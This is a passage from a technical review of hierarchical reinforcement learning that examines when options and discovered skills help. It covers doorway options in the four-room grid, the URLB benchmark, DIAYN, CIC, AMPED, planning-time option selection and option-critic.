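Options can slow learning even when their subgoals are well chosen. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) gave an agent the "right" subgoals from the start. The agent had four options in the four-room grid, each with an optimal policy for reaching one of the four doorways from any position. It began each episode in one corner room, and its only reward was near the far corner of the opposite room. Over 50 runs, this agent learned more slowly than one with no options.

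The problem was that doorway options slowed random exploration, as they also did in the eigenoption tests. Until the agent first finds the goal, it chooses at random, and every option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. It has about as many options as primitive actions, so it picks five primitive actions in a row only about once in 30 tries, and those actions must also lead toward the goal.

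Jong and colleagues found two remedies. They either introduced the options after 20 episodes, when the agent already had some idea of where the goal was, or made them unavailable in the room that contained the goal. Both made learning faster than with no options, but the first gives no help in finding the goal initially, and the second requires someone to know which room the goal is in.

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work* raises a different objection, that theoretical results in favour of options assume near-optimal ones, which are rarely available in practice. The four-room result is more troubling because the options in it were already optimal.

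Jong and colleagues also questioned earlier evidence for subgoal discovery. Many methods, including Q-Cut, learn an option by replaying recorded experience. Jong and colleagues gave one agent doorway options learned this way after 20 episodes. Another agent received no options but used the same number of replayed updates to learn the task itself, and it improved just as much. Some of the gains researchers attributed to subgoals may therefore have come from replay. Replay is unlikely to explain all of them, though, since L-Cut's subgoals worked much better than random ones.

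The exploration method mattered too. When the agent began with high value estimates for everything it had not tried, options made no difference, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try every alternative often enough to rule it out.

Options can also replace primitive actions. One agent could use only doorway options outside the goal's room and only primitive actions inside it. It learned about as fast as the agent whose options were unavailable there. The first agent made decisions in only about a quarter of the grid's 104 states, but somebody had told it which rooms to pass through. Jong and colleagues point out that an agent would normally have to explore those rooms to learn that they contain nothing useful, which would take up the time the options were supposed to save.

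### How much knowledge is in one general rule?

Defenders of discovery can accept all of this but argue that a general rule contains much less designer knowledge than a separate list of subgoals for each environment. They can also argue that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible problem, including ones with rewards scattered at random, whereas the tasks people set usually have some structure. Klissarov and colleagues note that the same bottlenecks often help with a family of tasks, which also spreads the work of finding them across those tasks.

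A rough count of bits partly supports the reply. Naming one of seven states takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, so choosing one subgoal for each of a thousand worlds the size of the two-room graph takes about 2,800 bits. Choosing one of the four methods in the first table takes 2 bits and is done only once. Inventing the method took far more knowledge than those 2 bits, but nobody has to repeat that work for each world.

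The general rule can lose its advantage if a person adjusts the settings for each world. Picking the best of ten combinations takes up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per world, which is more than naming the subgoal directly takes in a small world. The rule has the advantage again in larger worlds, since naming one cell of the four-room grid takes 6.7 bits and describing a subgoal in a video game takes many more.

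So the reply works best for methods whose settings stay the same across tasks. L-Cut used one set of thresholds in both the gridworld and Taxi, and Wayfarer used one set of settings for ten Atari games. DIAYN is a mixed case, because it kept the same entropy weight but changed the duration of its skills with the task.

The reply does not show that a general rule is free of assumptions about tasks. Wayfarer may have scored poorly in Beam Rider and Skiing because its assumptions didn't fit those games. A rule can also leave out something that matters in every environment. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier discovery methods for ignoring how the agent will later use its options in planning.

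Jong and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn some of these assumptions from experience. An agent that has fully explored several empty rooms might learn to go straight through the next one. It would then have a reason to treat doorways as subgoals without a designer supplying one, but only while new rooms resembled the old ones.

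## Who decides which discovered skills are useful?

Discovery usually produces more skills than any one task needs, so the useful ones still have to be selected. Picking one of 50 skills takes as much information as picking one of 50 states as a subgoal. If a person selects the skills, or sets the test used to select them, the selection still depends on designer knowledge.

### Picking the best skill by its reward

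DIAYN trains its skills without a task reward, but Eysenbach and colleagues used the task reward to choose among them. For each benchmark task, they took the highest-scoring skill and trained it further. They also reused the value estimates learned during discovery, because the best skill's intrinsic reward for being recognisable resembled the task's reward. That resemblance is partly a result of the selection, since running fast and being recognisable happen to go together for a skill that scores well on running.

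This works well when the reward is frequent. A half-cheetah gets more reward the faster it runs, so one episode with each skill is enough to rank them. With a sparse reward, most skills score zero and the ranking is useless. If the only reward in the two-room graph is at the door, DIAYN's two skills both score zero because they avoid the door. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that people could choose among the skills instead, which would be human labelling at a later stage.

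Another common approach scores the whole set of skills by how much of a chosen space it covers, which for walking robots is usually the floor. This requires no task, but the score depends on the choice of space. An ant robot with 16 different ways of turning on the spot would cover only a single square of the floor.

Park and colleagues, who developed GenDa, also rank methods by coverage, but they call it necessary but insufficient. METRA's failures from random starting points show why, since a coverage score measured from the usual start would not reflect them. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because a robot that sorts objects at a bench doesn't need to cover the floor.

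### Twelve tasks chosen by people

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent first practises without rewards for up to 2 million steps. It then receives a task and has 100,000 steps to learn it. There are three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip.
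- A four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump.
- A robot arm has to reach one of four targets.

The score compares the agent with a standard algorithm that trains on the task itself for 2 million steps. Laskin and colleagues took the bodies from an existing collection because researchers already knew it, it offers both numerical states and camera images, and it varies in difficulty. These are good reasons for a benchmark, but they have little to do with which tasks a future user will set.

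The step counts also show when it is fair to leave pre-training out of a plot, as the DIAYN experiments did. For a single task, pre-training and fine-tuning take 2.1 million steps, slightly more than training directly. For all four tasks of one body, they take 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for training directly. So pre-training would save steps from the second task onwards, if it led to the same final performance.

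The best of the eight pre-training methods tested reached only 40–70% of the target score. When the agents received numerical states, an agent with no pre-training was competitive with most of the methods. The three skill discovery methods, including DIAYN, did worst as a group. The other five rewarded the agent either for reaching states it could not yet predict or for collecting varied data. In half of the comparisons that tracked the length of pre-training, longer pre-training either failed to improve the results or made them worse.

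DIAYN's results with the robot arm were especially poor. On the task of reaching the top-left target, an arm without pre-training scored 116. An arm pre-trained with DIAYN for 100,000 steps scored 26, and one pre-trained for 2 million steps scored 11.

Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill methods had too few skills, 16 in DIAYN's case, and that earlier tests had hidden the problem. In several of the older environments, including the hopper's, a fall ends the episode and cuts off the reward. Episodes in the new benchmark have a fixed length, so they continue after a fall. A discriminator with 16 labels can then tell all the skills apart even if each is just a different way of lying on the ground.

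A simple experiment supports this explanation. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, gave a hopper a constant reward of 1 per step. In the older environment, this agent scored higher on the hopping task than DIAYN did. In a version with fixed-length episodes, both scored close to zero, while an agent rewarded for surprise did not. Part of DIAYN's success with the hopper therefore came from whoever decided that a fall ends the episode. (This cannot explain the half-cheetah's running skills, because its episodes have a fixed length in the older environment too.)

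### What later work changed

CIC, the method from the same paper, was the first skill discovery method to lead the benchmark. Its skill label is a list of 64 numbers, and it rewards the agent for changes of state unlike those it has seen before. A second network learns to match these changes to skills. CIC scored 79% higher than the best earlier skill method and 18% higher than the best other method of any kind.

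The skills may account for only part of the agent's performance. When Laskin and colleagues added a discriminator's score to the reward, as DIAYN would, the average score on the walker and the four-legged robot fell from 0.78 to 0.62. The behaviour came mainly from the search for variety, and the skill labels helped to organise it. The agent also used the task's reward to choose a skill, trying a range of them in the first 4,000 fine-tuning steps and keeping the best one. This choice made a substantial difference in two tests with the four-legged robot.

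In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) nearly solved the image version of the benchmark with an agent that had no discovered skills. During the reward-free phase, the agent explored by looking for surprises and learned a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. It then planned with this model and reached 93.59% of the target score, against 28% for a similar agent without pre-training.

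They also compared ways of collecting data for the world model. Skill discovery and random actions worked better for the arm, while the other approaches worked better for the walker and the four-legged robot, which account for eight of the benchmark's twelve tasks. A benchmark with eight arm tasks and four walking tasks might have ranked the methods differently, so the result depends partly on the choice of tasks.

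Knowing something about the task beforehand helped a lot in several experiments. Rajeswar and colleagues kept the behaviour learned in pre-training for the walking tasks, where rewards are frequent, but discarded it for the arm, where they are sparse. Keeping it for the arm made the results worse, probably because a habit of moving far from the start can carry the arm past its target. They also found that using value estimates from pre-training always hurt performance, unlike in the DIAYN experiments, where the researchers had first picked a skill that suited the task. An agent that knew the arm's reward during pre-training also had an advantage.

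Rajeswar and colleagues called for new benchmarks in which the environment changes between practice and test. Three years later, Xiao and colleagues still evaluated SD3 on the same twelve tasks with numerical states. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) also used those tasks in *AMPED*, and their agent outperformed both DIAYN and CIC.

AMPED addresses selection directly. Many earlier methods had picked a skill at random for fine-tuning. AMPED trains a selector, a second policy that chooses a skill at every step and learns from the task's reward. Cho and colleagues also proved that the best skill is easier to identify when the skills differ more. With S states and episodes of H steps, the chance of a wrong choice is at most η after n example trajectories, where

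$$n \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\bigl(S \ln 2 + \ln H - \ln \eta\bigr), \qquad \Delta = \delta - 2\varepsilon$$

Here δ is the smallest difference between any two skills in how they divide their time among the states, and ε is the same kind of difference between the best skill and the solution to the task. The result holds only if Δ is positive.

In the two-room graph, with four-step episodes and a 5% chance of error, 19 trajectories are enough if the skills never overlap and one of them matches the solution. Halving Δ raises the number to 74.

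But the proof assumes that these trajectories come from the solution itself, and an agent that could already produce them would not need to choose a skill. The theorem fits much better when a person demonstrates the task than when the agent is still looking for its first reward.

### Subgoals that suit a known set of tasks

Benchmarks measure usefulness after discovery. A more ambitious approach is to define it first and then work out which options are best.

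In 2014, Solway and colleagues proposed a way to score hierarchies for a known set of tasks. They treated a hierarchy as a statistical model of good behaviour. A hierarchy scores well if an agent choosing at random among its options is likely to produce the optimal behaviour for each task. Probabilities multiply across tasks, so the best hierarchy minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed per task.

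A simplified version of this measure works on the two-room graph. Suppose the agent chooses evenly among its primitive actions and at most one option, and an attempt succeeds if the agent takes a shortest route to the goal, even if it gets there partway through the option. The geometric mean number of attempts is then:

| Tasks | No option | Option to the door | Option to b1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two states in the same room | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
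| From one room to the other, in either direction | 63 | 24 | 43 |
| From anywhere in room A to b1 | 100 | 41 | 3.3 |

The door is the better subgoal if the agent has to cross in both directions, but b1 is far better if every task ends there. A bottleneck is therefore the most helpful subgoal when starts and goals are spread over both rooms. This justifies the bottleneck methods, but it also shows that they assume tasks are spread this way.

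Solway and colleagues then ran four experiments to see whether people settle on the same subgoals. Participants who had learned their way around a network of places tended to put a bus stop at the bottleneck. When asked to name a place along a route, they often thought of the bottleneck first. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people choosing between equally short solutions preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between regions.

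These results suggest that people find good subgoals without anyone pointing them out, which is encouraging for automatic discovery. But the experimenters still designed the networks and chose the journeys, and whoever applies the theory's measure has to supply the set of tasks.

### Options that minimise planning time

In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) measured usefulness more narrowly. Their planner works in sweeps, like the one in the four-room hallway experiment. They looked for the smallest set of options that lets the planner finish within a given number of sweeps, ℓ. Each option leads from one particular state to another.

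Suppose the goal in the two-room graph is b1. A state k steps from the goal gets its correct value after k sweeps, so the planner needs four sweeps. One option from a3 straight to b1 cuts this to two, because a3 is correct after the first sweep and its neighbours a1 and a2 are correct after the second. If the option starts at the door instead, the planner needs three, so the best place to start it is a3, next to the door.

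Finding the smallest set of options is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Jinnai and colleagues proved this using the set cover problem, in which one must pick the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item. Each possible starting state for an option "covers" the states that it brings within ℓ sweeps, so a fast way to choose the options would also solve set cover quickly.

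Their approximate algorithm uses the same connection:

1. Solve the task once, recording how each state's value depends on the others.
2. For each state s, list the states that would be correct within ℓ sweeps if an option led from s to the goal.
3. Use a standard approximation for set cover to pick a small number of lists that together include every state still too slow without options.
4. Create an option to the goal from the state that each chosen list belongs to.

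If actions always have the same result, the algorithm returns at most on the order of log n times as many options as the minimum, where n is the number of states. No fast algorithm can do fundamentally better unless P = NP. When actions have random results, even a good approximation is infeasible to compute, and the best guarantee is close to that of returning every candidate.

The first step solves the same task that the options are supposed to make easier. Jinnai and colleagues say this makes the algorithm impractical for planning, and they offer it as a benchmark for faster methods. On a four-room grid, the states with the highest betweenness were close to the best starting points, and options from them did almost as well as the optimal ones. This is good evidence for bottlenecks, but the comparison slightly favors them. For both betweenness and eigenoptions, the researchers tried every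 subset of four candidates and reported the best, and they connected each candidate to a goal they already knew.

The basic version therefore assumes a single task with a known goal. A more general version covers many tasks and looks for the fewest options that keep the average number of sweeps low. A person still has to supply the probability of each task, and the problem remains NP-hard.

### Preparing for the worst reward

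Eysenbach and colleagues' 2021 theorem about mutual information doesn't require a choice of task distribution, because it assumes that an adversary picks the reward. The theorem supports using the skills' average state distribution as a starting point, but the paper also explains why the individual skills can be the wrong ones.

Every policy spends a certain share of its time in each state. The shares an agent can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, one of the corners is optimal, and each corner is optimal for some reward. Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners, so each of them is useful for some task.

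But there are usually far too few distinct skills to cover all the corners. Except in special cases, the number of distinct skills is at most the number of states, S, while the number of corners can be as high as A^S with A actions. For a four-room grid with 104 states and four actions, the upper limit is 104 skills and about 4 × 10⁶² corners. The true number of corners is surely much smaller, but it can still be vastly larger than the number of skills.

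A small example shows how a useful behaviour drops out. Suppose a cleaning robot can follow any of three routines, or a mixture of them, with these shares of its time in each place:

| Routine | Kitchen | Hall | Charging dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Mutual information is highest when the robot uses routines 1 and 2 equally often and never uses routine 3. On average, routines 1 and 2 spend 45% of their time in the kitchen, 45% in the hall and 10% at the dock. Each has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.31 from this average, but routine 3's is only 0.04, so including it would make the skills harder to tell apart. If the task then rewards time at the dock, routine 3 earns twice as much reward as either learned skill.

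Choosing the skill with the highest reward, as in the DIAYN experiments, would work poorly here. Eysenbach and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and their result "casts doubt on the use of the skills themselves" for solving later tasks. Two alternatives, adding actions to the objective and training one skill for each state-action pair, also miss some optimal policies.

The theorem assumes that the agent adapts in a single exact step, which is a particular problem when rewards are sparse. A real agent can only change its policy, and it has to explore to learn which states the new policy leads to. The theorem assumes the cleaning robot knows the reward at the dock and can shift its time to match, but a real robot might never have found that reward. With the adversary, the designer doesn't have to choose a task distribution, but the theorem leaves out the search for reward, which is the reason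 for wanting subgoals in the first place.

### Letting the task's reward choose

Perhaps nobody has to define usefulness, because an agent could adjust its options while it learns a task and keep whatever earns more reward. Option-critic, a 2017 method by Bacon, Harb and Precup, does this by training options and their stopping rules on the task's reward.

Its rule for stopping compares two estimates. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) the value of choosing again. The agent makes the option more likely to stop in s when

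$$Q(s,o) - V(s) < 0$$

If the agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the highest of the Q values. The difference is then never positive, so learning can only raise the probability of stopping. This explains why the options tend to shrink to single steps. Suppose the estimates for two equally good options at a3 are 0.81 and 0.79 only because of noise. The agent will learn to abandon the second one there, although it loses nothing by continuing.

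The penalty for switching, η, changes the condition to Q(s, o) − V(s) + η < 0. With η = 0.05, the option in this example continues, but if η is high enough, no option ever stops.

The other known collapse, in which a single option carries out the whole task, resembles VIC's tendency to practise only a few skills. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a higher-level policy stops selecting options that look bad, so these get no reward from which to improve. DIAYN avoids this by choosing skills at random, which it can do only because it isn't being trained to solve a task at that stage.

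Option-critic has a clear advantage over the formal definitions because it measures usefulness by the reward the agent is trained to maximize. In a four-room test where the goal moved partway through training, its agent recovered faster than agents without options. But it cannot help the agent find the first reward, because until then every value estimate is the same and the agent cannot distinguish good options from bad ones.

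In 2021, Veeriah and colleagues used task rewards to learn the subgoals themselves. Each option in their method has its own network, which defines an intrinsic reward and a stopping rule. Learning takes place at two levels:

1. The option's policy learns to earn the intrinsic reward.
2. A manager learns to solve several tasks by choosing among options and primitive actions.
3. The method works out how a small change to each option's reward and stopping rule would have altered what the policy learned, and so how much task reward the agent would have earned.
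4. It changes the reward and stopping rule in the direction that would have earned more.

The calculation in the third step is called a meta-gradient because it follows the effect of a change through the learning process. It credits a subgoal for making an agent better at its tasks, which is close to what a good designer tries to do by hand. In gridworlds and 3D navigation, the resulting options helped a newly initialised manager learn tasks that were not part of the training.

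This is the most direct way to decide which skills are useful, and it needs no theory about doorways or diversity. It does need a family of training tasks, and the agent has to earn rewards on them before the method has anything to learn from. If every training task in the two-room graph ends at b1, the method will tend to produce an option for going to b1. If the tasks cross in both directions, the door is a better subgoal. The designer no longer names the subgoal but still influences it by choosing the tasks, and may have to include easy ones so that the agent can earn its first rewards.

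Sometimes an agent's past work supplies that family of tasks, so a designer doesn't have to invent it. A delivery robot receives new destinations every day, and its past deliveries are a fair sample of future requests. Once the robot can complete some deliveries, selecting skills by task reward adds little work. An agent facing one long task with a single reward at the end, like the one in Montezuma's Revenge, has no such record of past tasks.
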